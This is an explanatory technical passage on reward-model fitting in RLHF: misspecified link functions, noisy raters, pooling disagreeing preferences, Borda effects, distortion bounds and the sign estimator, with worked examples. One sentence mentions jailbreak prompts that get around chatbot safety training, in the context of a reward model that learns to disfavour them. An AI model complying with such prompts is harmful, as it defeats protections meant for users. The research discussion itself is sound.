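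The guarantee fails without balance. Add a response D with reward 5 to the example, and suppose raters compare only A with B, B with C, and C with D. D beats C 94.4% of the time, which puts its fitted reward 2.82 above C's. The fitted gap is 1.68 between A and B and also between B and C, so A's fitted reward is 3.36 above C's. The model therefore ranks A above D, although D is better. It also reproduces all three observed win rates exactly, so the developer can't detect the error from the fit.

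Reward models that score responses by their features need a different condition. Suppose raters' choices depend on $x$, the difference between two responses' features, only through the reward gap $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ is the vector of true weights. Suppose also that among comparisons with the same reward gap, the average of $x$ is proportional to that gap. This holds when the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

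For any candidate weights $b$, the value of $b\cdot x$ may vary among comparisons with the same true gap, but this variation is unrelated to which response wins. Because the logistic loss is convex, replacing $b\cdot x$ with its average over those comparisons, which is a multiple of $\theta\cdot x$, never raises the average loss. The best weights are therefore a multiple of the true ones. The wrong link function changes only their scale, so the model still ranks responses correctly.

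Econometricians and statisticians worked out results of this kind in the 1980s. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, dealt with discrete choice models that assume the wrong distribution. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, covered a broader class of regression estimates and suggested checking whether the features are elliptically symmetric, as normally distributed features are. For least squares, Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, noted that the estimated direction may be wrong when the condition on averages fails, and they bounded the error.

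The features of chatbot responses are often far from normally distributed. Suppose that getting a fact right adds 5 to a response's reward and each polite phrase adds 1. In the training pairs, the two responses differ either in the fact or by one polite phrase, never both, and 10% of raters' choices are again coin flips. Raters choose the correct response 94.4% of the time and the politer one 70.8% of the time. The fitted weights are 2.82 for the fact and 0.89 for a polite phrase. With these weights, a wrong answer with four polite phrases scores 3.54 and a correct answer with none scores 2.82. Their true rewards are 4 and 5, so the wrong link function has reversed their order.

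### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, a requirement they call order consistency, and that its choice probabilities don't need to be accurate. For any strictly increasing function $h$, the rewards $r$ and $h(r)$ rank responses the same way, and in their view optimising either gives the same result.

The argument holds for best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot drafts several responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. It doesn't hold for RLHF with a KL penalty, where the trained policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so its probabilities depend on the size of the reward gaps.

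For the three responses above, with equal reference probabilities and $\beta=1$, the policy based on the true rewards produces A 86.7% of the time and has an average true reward of 3.70. With the fitted rewards, it produces A 79.1% of the time and its average true reward is 3.51. The loss is modest, and because both gaps shrank by the same factor, a developer could undo it by lowering $\beta$ to 0.76. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by trial and error might well correct the problem without noticing it.

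When the gaps are unequal, no single change to $\beta$ corrects them all. If the true rewards are 5, 1 and 0, the same careless raters and balanced comparisons give fitted gaps of 2.40 instead of 4 and 0.80 instead of 1. The wide gap shrinks by 40%, but the narrow one shrinks by only 20%. A $\beta$ that restores the correct odds between the top two responses therefore makes the odds between the bottom two 3.8 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1.

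The spacing between rewards can even determine which response the policy favours. In the earlier example, A has a reward of 4 and B has a reward of 2. If the reference policy produces B 1,000 times as often as A and $\beta=0.25$, the true gap of 2 multiplies the odds of A by $e^8$, about 2,980, so the trained policy favours A by 3 to 1. The fitted gap of 1.53 still ranks A above B, but it multiplies the odds of A by only about 450, so the policy favours B by more than 2 to 1.

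Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker result in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. If a reward model ranks responses in the right order, the policy that exactly solves the KL-penalized problem earns a higher average true reward than the reference policy. The improvement can be tiny. With $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities, fitted rewards of 0.04, 0.02 and 0 for A, B and C are in the right order but raise the average true reward only from 2.00 to 2.03.

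Showing that a model has the right order is also hard. Sun and colleagues give a lower bound on how often a reward model orders pairs correctly, based on how often it agrees with raters' answers. In the example, even a model with the perfect order agrees with only 87% of answers, because raters make mistakes. At that level of agreement the bound is below zero, so it doesn't show that the model orders any pairs correctly.

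They also propose a simpler alternative to Bradley–Terry, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison and uses the log-odds as the reward. When comparisons are balanced, this also preserves the order of the responses, but the gaps between their rewards depend on which opponents they faced. For A, B and C, it gives gaps of 2.61 with fully attentive raters and 2.07 with the careless ones, which is close to the true gap of 2 only by coincidence.

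### Small changes near certainty

Log-odds rise steeply near certainty, as in the sycophancy counterexample. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) analyzes how this affects pairs that raters never compare. For such a pair, A and B, a Bradley–Terry model calculates the odds of A over B by multiplying the odds of A over a third option, C, by the odds of C over B.

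In the paper's example, A beats C about 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. One trained model gives A a 99.99% chance of beating C, and another gives it 98.01%. Both are within one percentage point of the data for that pair. The first model's odds for A over B are its odds for A over C times the odds for C over B. That is 9,999 × 0.0204, or about 204, which is a probability of 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) The second model's odds are 49.3 × 0.0204, or about 1, so it predicts 50%.

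When A beats C about 99% of the time and C beats B about 2% of the time, a small change in A's win rate over C moves the logistic model's prediction for A over B by about 22 times as much. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit in any model where the probability rises smoothly and symmetrically with the reward gap and approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes. Replacing the logistic curve with the probit therefore doesn't remove the problem. Their proof doesn't cover the linear link because it reaches 0 and 1 at finite gaps.

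Xu and Kankanhalli also tested whether a chatbot behaves this way by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In one set of runs, dogs were preferred to cats 99% of the time, the preference for cats over birds varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and no example compared dogs with birds. Under Bradley–Terry, raising the preference for cats over birds from 0 to 5% should raise the preference for dogs over birds from 0 to 84%. The trained model's preference between dogs and birds did swing from near 0 to near 100% over fairly small changes in the data, but not always where the theory predicted. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in optimisation may explain the mismatch.

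They propose collecting rankings of three or more responses, which they find less sensitive. Rankings cost more to collect, and the analysis assumes Luce's axiom. They also compare the probability of a whole ranking with the probability of a single preference, so it is hard to say how much steadier the rewards themselves would be.

### Leaving the link function unknown

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, removes the need to choose a curve, or link function. His method assumes that choice probabilities rise with the reward gap but lets the data determine how. The method is semiparametric because the policy has parameters to fit, while the link function can have any increasing shape.

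The method starts from the policy formula. The best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies $\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))=r(y)/\beta-\log Z$. Subtracting this equation for response $y_0$ from the same equation for $y_1$ removes $Z$:

$$r(y_1)-r(y_0)=\beta\,t,\qquad t=\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)}$$

Raters prefer $y_1$ with probability $\Phi(\beta t)$, where $\Phi$ is the unknown link function. Since $\Phi$ is unknown, it can absorb $\beta$, so the probability is some increasing function of $t$. Statisticians call this a single-index model because the prompt and both responses affect the choice only through one number, $t$. The developer looks for the policy whose index $t$ best explains the choices, then sets the penalty strength to keep the policy within a chosen KL divergence of the reference policy.

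The spacing of the rewards can be determined even when the curve is unknown. In the worked example, raters prefer A to B exactly as often as they prefer B to C, so under any strictly increasing curve those two gaps are equal, and the gap between A and C is twice as large. That gives the spacing up to a scale factor, which the KL limit then fixes. In general, this requires data with many overlapping chains of gaps, and three responses with unequal gaps would not be enough.

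Kallus develops three learners:

- **Profiled (PSPO)** finds, for each candidate policy, the increasing curve that fits the choices best, and then improves the policy. It converges to the right policy, but he proves no rate, and the loss surface is rough.
- **Orthogonalized (OSPO)** estimates the curve by smoothing the observed choices against the index. Its design makes small errors in the curve matter little, since their effect on the policy is of second order. The loss can't tell an index from its negative, so the developer has to check afterwards which sign agrees with the raters.
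- **Ranking (RSPO)** needs no curve. It compares pairs of comparisons and looks for an index that is higher where $y_1$ won than where $y_0$ won. In practice Kallus replaces this objective with a smooth logistic version that his main theorem doesn't cover.

He tested them on simulated choices from a mixture of two shifted logistic curves. At the largest shift, the simulated raters choose the better response 51% of the time at a gap of 0.5, 75% at 1.5 and 99% at 2.5, as if they barely notice a difference until it passes a threshold. Each run used 1,000 comparisons among ten actions, and he repeated each setting 1,000 times. With a logistic link, DPO and all three learners did well. As the shift grew, DPO and RSPO got worse. PSPO stayed roughly level but did less well overall, and OSPO did best throughout.

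A second experiment used the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, with a separate reward model standing in for the true reward. The pattern was similar, except that OSPO and PSPO were noisier and RSPO was the most stable of the three. Because the experiment had only four repetitions, Kallus advises reading the result qualitatively. Neither experiment used human raters, so they show that the methods can work with an unusual curve but not that human choices follow one.

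These methods allow the curve to be unknown but assume that the same curve applies to every comparison. If raters are careful on short prompts and careless on long ones, there are at least two curves, and the guarantees no longer hold. Kallus also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy. This can be false even when the link function is right, and the three learners may then produce three different policies. He notes that if the curve may vary between comparisons, and we know only that equal rewards mean 50–50 choices, then with flexible models we can generally learn from the data only which response is better, not by how much.

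### Using only the direction of improvement

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating reward gaps. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, and raters compare what the old and new policies produce. If the new policy wins a majority of the comparisons, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change; otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction. As long as the link function is increasing, smooth and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero, the algorithm can use the majority vote without converting win rates to rewards.

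They tested it on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with simulated raters who followed either a logistic or a linear link. Online DPO, reinforcement learning with a reward model, and an earlier algorithm called ZPG all assumed the logistic link. Evolution strategies, which keeps whichever policy the raters prefer, did not assume any link. The table gives the average true reward of the final policy.

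| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and RL | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategies | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG is the closest comparison because it makes the same kind of random changes but uses the logistic curve to convert the raters' choices into reward differences. Under the linear link, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost fewer than 50 on each. Zhang and Ying attribute the losses to the wrong link function. But evolution strategies assumes no link function and still lost 414 points on Hopper, so the wrong link can't be the whole explanation. Changing the link also changes how noisy the raters are.

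Using only the sign means that a majority vote can favour the wrong policy. If a change makes six responses in ten slightly better and the other four disastrous, it may win most comparisons while lowering the average reward. Zhang and Ying address this in their theory by having raters judge the average quality of large batches, though they acknowledge that people may do this poorly. The algorithm also needs fresh comparisons at every step, so it can't learn from an existing dataset.

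### Losses that cancel flipped labels

If the problem is careless answers in an existing dataset, the developer can change the loss instead. A coin flip gives the wrong answer half the time, so 10% coin flips have the same effect as reversing 5% of attentive answers. Let $e$ be the share of reversed answers and $\ell(z)$ the loss when the recorded winner's reward exceeds the loser's by $z$. Nishimori and colleagues use losses for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$. The average loss on the noisy answers is then

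$$(1-e)\,\ell(z)+e\,\ell(-z)=(1-2e)\,\ell(z)+eK$$

If $e$ is below a half, the rewards that minimise this also minimise the loss on clean answers, and the developer doesn't need to know $e$. The usual logistic loss lacks this property. Its penalty for a reversed answer keeps increasing as the fitted gap grows, which is why it shrank the gaps in the example.

The sigmoid loss, $\ell(z)=1/(1+e^{z})$, for example, qualifies. On a single pair with gap $g$, its average is linear in $\sigma(g)$, so whenever raters prefer A more than half the time, the best fitted gap is infinite. The loss recovers the order of A, B and C perfectly, but not their spacing. Nishimori and colleagues rely on their theorem that the right order is enough to improve on the reference policy. In practice, the fitted gaps depend on when training stops and on what the network can express.

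The cancellation also requires a constant error rate. Nishimori and colleagues allow raters to make more mistakes when the better response comes second than when it comes first, and show that these errors act like a single average rate. They don't allow the rate to depend on the responses themselves, so raters who skim long answers and pick them anyway would violate their assumption. If the reward model has limited flexibility, those raters' errors could still bias the result.

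## Pooling feedback from people who disagree

Changing the link function or the loss can correct for careless answers, but only if raters agree about the underlying rewards. Many disagreements come from different preferences rather than mistakes. If one person wants a short summary and another wants a long one, a developer who pools their comparisons fits a single reward to both.

Pooling can break the Bradley–Terry model even when each person follows it exactly. Suppose three equally large groups of raters have the following utilities, where a utility is one person's own reward for a response:

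| | A | B | C | Chance of preferring A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Group 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2% |
| Group 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 88% |

If the developer asks a random rater each time, A beats B in 59% of comparisons, the average of the last column, and B beats C and C beats A equally often. No single set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, although each rater ranks the three without a cycle. Bradley–Terry requires the log-odds of A over B and of B over C to add up to the log-odds of A over C. Each rater's log-odds do, but averaging the raters' probabilities doesn't preserve those sums. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of several.

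### A mild majority and a strong minority

With only two responses, Bradley–Terry always fits the pooled data perfectly, because any win rate corresponds to some reward gap. The gap can still be a poor guide to what people want. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a family of cases in which the gap has the wrong sign.

Suppose a chatbot can end a reply with or without a joke. Relative to no joke, 70% of people value the joke at +1 and 30% value it at −10. The mean utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. The share of people who choose the joke is

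$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-10)=0.7\times 0.731+0.3\times 0.00005=51.2\%$$

so the fitted reward is log(51.2/48.8), or about +0.05. If the two replies are equally likely under the reference policy and the KL penalty is $\beta=0.1$, the trained chatbot jokes 62% of the time. With the mean utility as the reward, it would almost never joke. Making the minority's dislike a hundred times stronger would lower the mean utility to −299 but leave the joke's share at 51.2%.

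The minority loses because each comparison counts as one vote. Someone who already rejects the joke every time has no way to reject it more. Aouad and colleagues turn this into a formula for reward models that compute a weighted sum of features. Let $\theta$ be one rater's weights and $x$ the difference in features between two responses. The fitted weights $\hat\theta$ make the predicted average features of winning responses match the observed ones:

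$$E_x[\sigma(\hat\theta\cdot x)\,x]=E_\theta E_x[\sigma(\theta\cdot x)\,x]$$

If $x$ follows a normal distribution centred on zero with covariance $\Sigma$, then $E_x[\sigma(\theta\cdot x)\,x]=\Sigma\,\theta\,E_x[\sigma'(\theta\cdot x)]$. Substituting this on both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ gives

$$\hat\theta\;\propto\;E_\theta[w(\theta)\,\theta],\qquad w(\theta)=E_x[\sigma'(\theta\cdot x)]$$

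The fit is therefore a weighted average of the raters, with implicit weights $w(\theta)$. Since $\sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ is the variance of a choice at gap $z$, raters whose choices are predictable get low weights. With a single feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, the weights look like this:

| Strength of preference, $\theta$ | Implicit weight, $w$ | Influence on the fit, $w\theta$ |
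|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| No limit | approaches 0 | approaches 0.40 |

A rater who cares ten times as much has only 1.9 times the influence. (With normally distributed features, the formula from Aouad and colleagues implies that influence levels off as raters become more decided. They write that the influence of the most decided raters falls to zero, which is true for a fixed pair of responses.) If 70% of raters have a weight of +1 on the feature and 30% have −10, the total is 0.7 × 0.207 − 0.3 × 0.393 = +0.027, so the fitted weight is again positive.

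The mean utility may not be the right target. In a Bradley–Terry model, a person's unit of utility is the gap at which they choose the better response 73% of the time. Someone who finds jokes mildly annoying but never fails to notice one would also get −10. Averaging utilities treats consistency as strength of feeling, and the two may differ. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average. They say that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of utilities give the same ranking for every set of utilities consistent with the data, and that unequal weights need a special justification. They also say that the choice is ultimately social and political.

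### Hidden context and Borda scores

Disagreement between people is one case of a wider problem, which is that a rater's judgement can depend on things that aren't inputs to the reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these things hidden context. The rater's identity is usually hidden context, as are the criterion the rater was applying, passing errors of judgement and, if it affects the rating, the day of the week.

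They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fit to balanced comparisons ranks responses by Borda score, whatever the hidden context is. A developer who pools comparisons from many people is therefore combining their preferences with a voting rule, the Borda count, probably without having chosen it.

Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If 80% of users have this preference, the grant information loses 80% of its comparisons, and the assistant learns to leave it out. Most users gain slightly, while students who need the grant may not find out how to pay for college.

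The Borda rule can also favour a compromise that few people want. Shirali and colleagues consider three equally common types of user who read summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest mean utility but gets the highest reward, because it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons. The gap in fitted reward is only about 0.01, so the model also doesn't capture how much types A and B care.

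Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may gain by lying. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, A, C. If all of them choose according to their rankings, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, so its Borda score is 80%, against 70% for B. If the minority pretends to prefer C to A, A's score falls to 60% and B comes first.

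Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A response that some raters love and others hate should get a wide range. They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict without data on which criterion each rater had used. Penalizing responses with wide ranges also made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training, often by setting helpfulness against harmlessness.

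In later work, Shirali and colleagues, who extended the Borda result to DPO, prove that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous comparisons can consistently estimate how much reward gaps vary between raters. The width of those fitted ranges therefore depends partly on the shape the modeller assumed. It can still be a useful warning that raters disagree, but it doesn't measure how much they disagree.

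### Who compares which responses

Hidden context does more damage when it also affects which responses a rater sees. Suppose programmers and beginners use the same coding assistant, with these utilities:

| | A: code only | B: step-by-step lesson | C: code with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Beginners | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The developer shows A and B to programmers, who prefer A 88% of the time, and B and C to beginners, who prefer B 88% of the time. The fitted model puts A's reward 2 above B's and B's 2 above C's, so it predicts that A beats C 98% of the time. In fact, both groups prefer C to A, each by 73% to 27%. The developer can't detect the error from the data because the model matches both observed win rates exactly.

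Assigning pairs to raters at random prevents this. If the two groups are equally large and every pair comes up equally often, the Borda scores are 37% for A, 50% for B and 63% for C. More generally, this design gives C a higher reward than A whenever everyone has a higher utility for C.

Developers can't always randomise which annotators judge which topics. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, note that crowdworkers at Anthropic could talk to the models about any topic they liked. The people who ask about Python then also judge the answers about Python, and a reward model that generalises across topics applies their tastes to other topics too.

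Even with random assignment, the fitted ranking still depends on how often each response is sampled. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the raters have utilities of 6, 1 and 4 for responses 1, 2 and 3, and the other half have 3, 9 and 4. When response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two split the rest, the fit ranks response 2 first, but when response 3's share is 4%, it ranks response 1 first.

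To see how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They then calculated Borda scores under different sampling frequencies. Some change in the frequencies altered the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. In half of the affected cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one answer to another was enough. The respondents didn't make pairwise comparisons, so the results depend on the formula that converted survey answers into utilities.

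Near-duplicate responses can unintentionally change how often each kind of response appears in comparisons, and this can change the ranking. Suppose raters compare three descriptions of Paris, which focus on romance, art and food. They prefer romance to art 60% of the time, romance to food 70% of the time, and art to food 85% of the time. The Borda score, which is a description's average win rate against the others, is 65% for romance and 62.5% for art. If we add a second food description almost identical to the first, romance's score rises to 66.7%, but art's rises to 70% because its average now counts the 85% win rate over food twice.

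Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit has this weakness and propose a weighted fit that avoids it. They represent each response as a point in a space of features and give it a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. Each comparison is then weighted by the product of its two responses' weights. A response and its near-copy split roughly the weight the response had alone, so adding the copy barely changes the rewards.

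They tested this on descriptions of Paris written by the language model GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated three types of rater with different interests in food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art had the highest after they added near-copies. The weighted fit gave about the same rewards with and without the near-copies. They caution that a single constructed case doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice.

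The guarantee also assumes that every rater gives similar utilities to responses with similar features. Two sentences that differ only in whether they name Jacob Zuma or Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president may have similar features, but one of them is wrong. The weighted fit would treat them as near-copies. It also pools raters' votes much as before, so it would still give the joke a positive reward.

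### What unlabelled comparisons cannot identify

In the joke example, a developer might hope to recover the mean utility with a better estimator. If each answer comes from a different, anonymous person, no estimator can do it. The data contain a single number, the 51.2% of people who choose the joke, and very different populations produce that number:

- 70% value the joke at +1 and 30% at −10, for a mean of −2.3.
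- Everyone values it at about +0.05.
- 33% value it at +10 and 67% at −1, for a mean of about +2.7.

Procaccia and colleagues prove a general version for two raters and two responses, showing that any algorithm's error can be arbitrarily large for some pair of raters, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous link function and show that even the ranking by mean utility can't be recovered. Additional assumptions can help. A modeller who correctly assumes that there are only a few types of rater, and has comparisons among enough responses, can sometimes use results for such mixtures to identify the types. The identification then depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the data.

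### How much average utility pooling can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage with a ratio called distortion. A method's distortion is the best average utility that a developer who knows everyone's utilities could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that users may get a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

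They scale every utility to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(s(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $s$ is the sharpness of people's choices. At $s=5$, a person picks the best possible response over the worst 99.3% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable. Take $s=5$ and suppose that just under 20% of people value response $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value $a$ at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Every pair then splits 50–50, so the comparisons give no hint that $a$ is special. Its average utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for the others. With many responses to choose from, any method will almost certainly miss it and lose a factor of about 2.5. Gölz and colleagues show that when each person answers once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

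$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is 1.08 at $s=1$, 2.5 at $s=5$ and 5.0 at $s=10$. It grows with $s$ because sharper choices carry less information about how strongly people feel.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It estimates how often raters prefer one response to another, rather than fitting a reward to each response, and uses these estimates to set up a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response and scores the share of raters who prefer its response minus the share who prefer the other's. The trained policy is an equilibrium strategy, so no policy within the permitted KL divergence of the reference policy beats it more than half the time. In the earlier example where A narrowly beats both B and C but B has the highest Borda score, RLHF ranks B first, while the Nash policy, with no limit on divergence, always produces A.

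The proof rests on one inequality. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is $L=1/4$. Between a gap of zero and the largest possible gap $s$, its average slope is a smaller number $\ell$. Drawing straight lines with these two slopes bounds any win rate by average utilities:

$$P(x\text{ beats }y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;s\,\bigl(L\,\bar u(x)-\ell\,\bar u(y)\bigr)$$

Let $x$ come from the Nash policy and $y$ from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash policy's, which equals the limit above.

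RLHF does worse, and DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis:

| Method | Free to choose any policy | Limited KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, one answer per person | about $s/2$ | about $s/2$ |
| Nash learning | about $s/2$ | about $s/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | between about $s$ and order $s^2$ | at least exponential in $s$ |

These figures describe growth at large $s$, and the exponential case needs an unusual setup. In one example, $s=10$ and there are three responses. Nearly everyone values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, but one person in a thousand values $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0. Almost all comparisons involve $c$, which nearly always wins. It loses 0.10% of its comparisons with $b$ and 0.06% of those with $a$, so $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$. If the reference policy practically never produces $c$, the KL limit rules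 $c$ out for the trained policy too, and training can only move probability between $a$ and $b$. RLHF moves it to $b$, which has an average utility of 0.001, although $a$ would have given 0.1.

Gölz and colleagues say that their construction depends on this mismatch between the responses raters compare and the ones the reference policy produces, and they leave open what happens without it. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, answered in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply keeps the assumption that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, and it keeps average utility as the goal, but it changes two things:

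- **The mismatch has a limit.** Gölz and colleagues allow the two distributions to differ by any amount. Oko and colleagues let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between them.
- **The rewards have a limit.** Oko and colleagues study RLHF with clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards, while Gölz and colleagues use the maximum-likelihood rewards unchanged.

Under these assumptions, and for a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion grows like $sB$, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order $s$, which is the best possible order. The exponential loss therefore comes from the mismatch and not from disagreement alone.

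How reassuring this is depends on $B$. There is little mismatch if a developer collects comparisons on the reference policy's own responses, but there may be a lot if the developer reuses comparisons of another model's responses. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time, so small differences compound in long responses. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% per token in the same direction, the log ratio after 300 tokens is about 15. In its summary for general readers, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

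Neither result helps the minority in the joke example. In Gölz and colleagues' terms, with $s=10$, the joke is worth 0.1 to 70% of people and its absence is worth 1 to the other 30%. The averages are 0.07 with the joke and 0.30 without. Without a KL limit, both RLHF and Nash learning always include the joke and lose a factor of 4.3, which is within the guarantee of 5.0. The ratio also depends on where the zero is on each person's utility scale. If the majority valued the joke at 1 and its absence at 0.9, every choice probability would be the same, but the averages would be 0.70 and 0.93, and the loss would be only a factor of 1.3. A distortion bound is a worst case over such possibilities, so it is better suited to comparing methods than to predicting how dissatisfied users will be.

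Serving different people different responses avoids part of the loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash guarantee to many overlapping groups of users, if the developer knows who belongs to which group. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. The distortion in each method's worst group was 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.08 for the group-based method. Both are far below the worst-case bounds for sharp choices, though four coffees are a much simpler problem than chatbot responses.

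### The sign estimator

No method can recover the mean utility for every population, so Aouad and colleagues look for an assumption that lets them recover at least the ranking. They assume that people are spread symmetrically around the average person, so any pattern of deviations from the mean utilities is as common as the opposite pattern. Economists often make the stronger assumption that tastes follow a normal distribution.

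If preferences are distributed symmetrically around their mean, the majority prefers the response with the higher mean utility in every pair. When two responses have equal mean utility, for everyone who leans towards one, someone else leans equally towards the other, so the vote splits 50–50. Raising one response's mean utility then raises its share above half. The sign estimator therefore ignores the size of the win rates and selects the reward function whose ranking agrees with the most individual choices.

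Symmetry has to hold for the whole pattern of deviations across responses. Aouad and colleagues state it for one response at a time, but their proof needs it for differences between responses. The three groups at the start of this section show that symmetry for each response isn't enough. Each response has utilities of 4, 2 and 0, which are symmetric around 2, and all three means are equal, yet 59% of choices favour A over B. The joke example isn't symmetric either, because a minority lies far from the mean on one side. In that example, both the sign estimator and the standard fit wrongly rank the response preferred by the 51% first.

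Counting agreements gives a loss that changes in jumps and is hard to optimise, so in practice Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that they make steeper as training proceeds. At any fixed steepness, this is equivalent to the sigmoid loss that Nishimori and colleagues used against flipped labels. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the estimator's guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a typical estimator. It recovers the weights only up to a scale factor, which the developer can absorb into the KL penalty.

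For a test, Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people. Each was a persona built from one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini read a summary of the answers and estimated how likely that person would be to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a weight vector with 2,880 entries to each persona and treated those vectors as the truth. With 200,000 simulated choices, the results were:

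| | Standard fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the fitted weights and the true mean weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs on which the fit disagrees with the true mean utility | about 12% | about 8% |

The personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on it holding exactly. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used each rater's identity to sort people into two, three or five groups with separate rewards. Using two groups improved on the standard fit, but using three or five did worse than using two, perhaps because each group had less data.

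The disagreement rate is probably a better guide to practical benefit than the angle. Even at an angle of 63°, the standard fit ordered about 88% of pairs correctly, presumably because many of the 2,880 features hardly affect the choice between typical responses. The personas' choice probabilities also differed by only 10 percentage points on average. The sign estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas. It is unknown whether real raters would show the same pattern, since every choice in the experiment came from the fitted vectors.

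### Several answers from each person

Keeping track of who gave which answer supplies information that no estimator can extract from anonymous data. Return to the three populations in which 51.2% of people choose the joke, and suppose that the developer puts the same choice to each person several times. If a person's answers are independent of each other given their utility, the populations begin to separate:

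| Population | Mean utility | Chooses the joke both times out of two | Chooses it all three times out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at +1, 30% at −10 | −2.3 | 37% | 27% |
| Everyone at +0.05 | +0.05 | 26% | 13% |
| 33% at +10, 67% at −1 | +2.7 | 38% | 35% |

Two answers from each person are enough to tell a divided population from a united one. They barely distinguish the population that hates the joke on average from the one that loves it, but adding a third answer makes the difference clear. Real people remember their earlier answers, so a developer would have to ask each person different questions that reveal the same taste.

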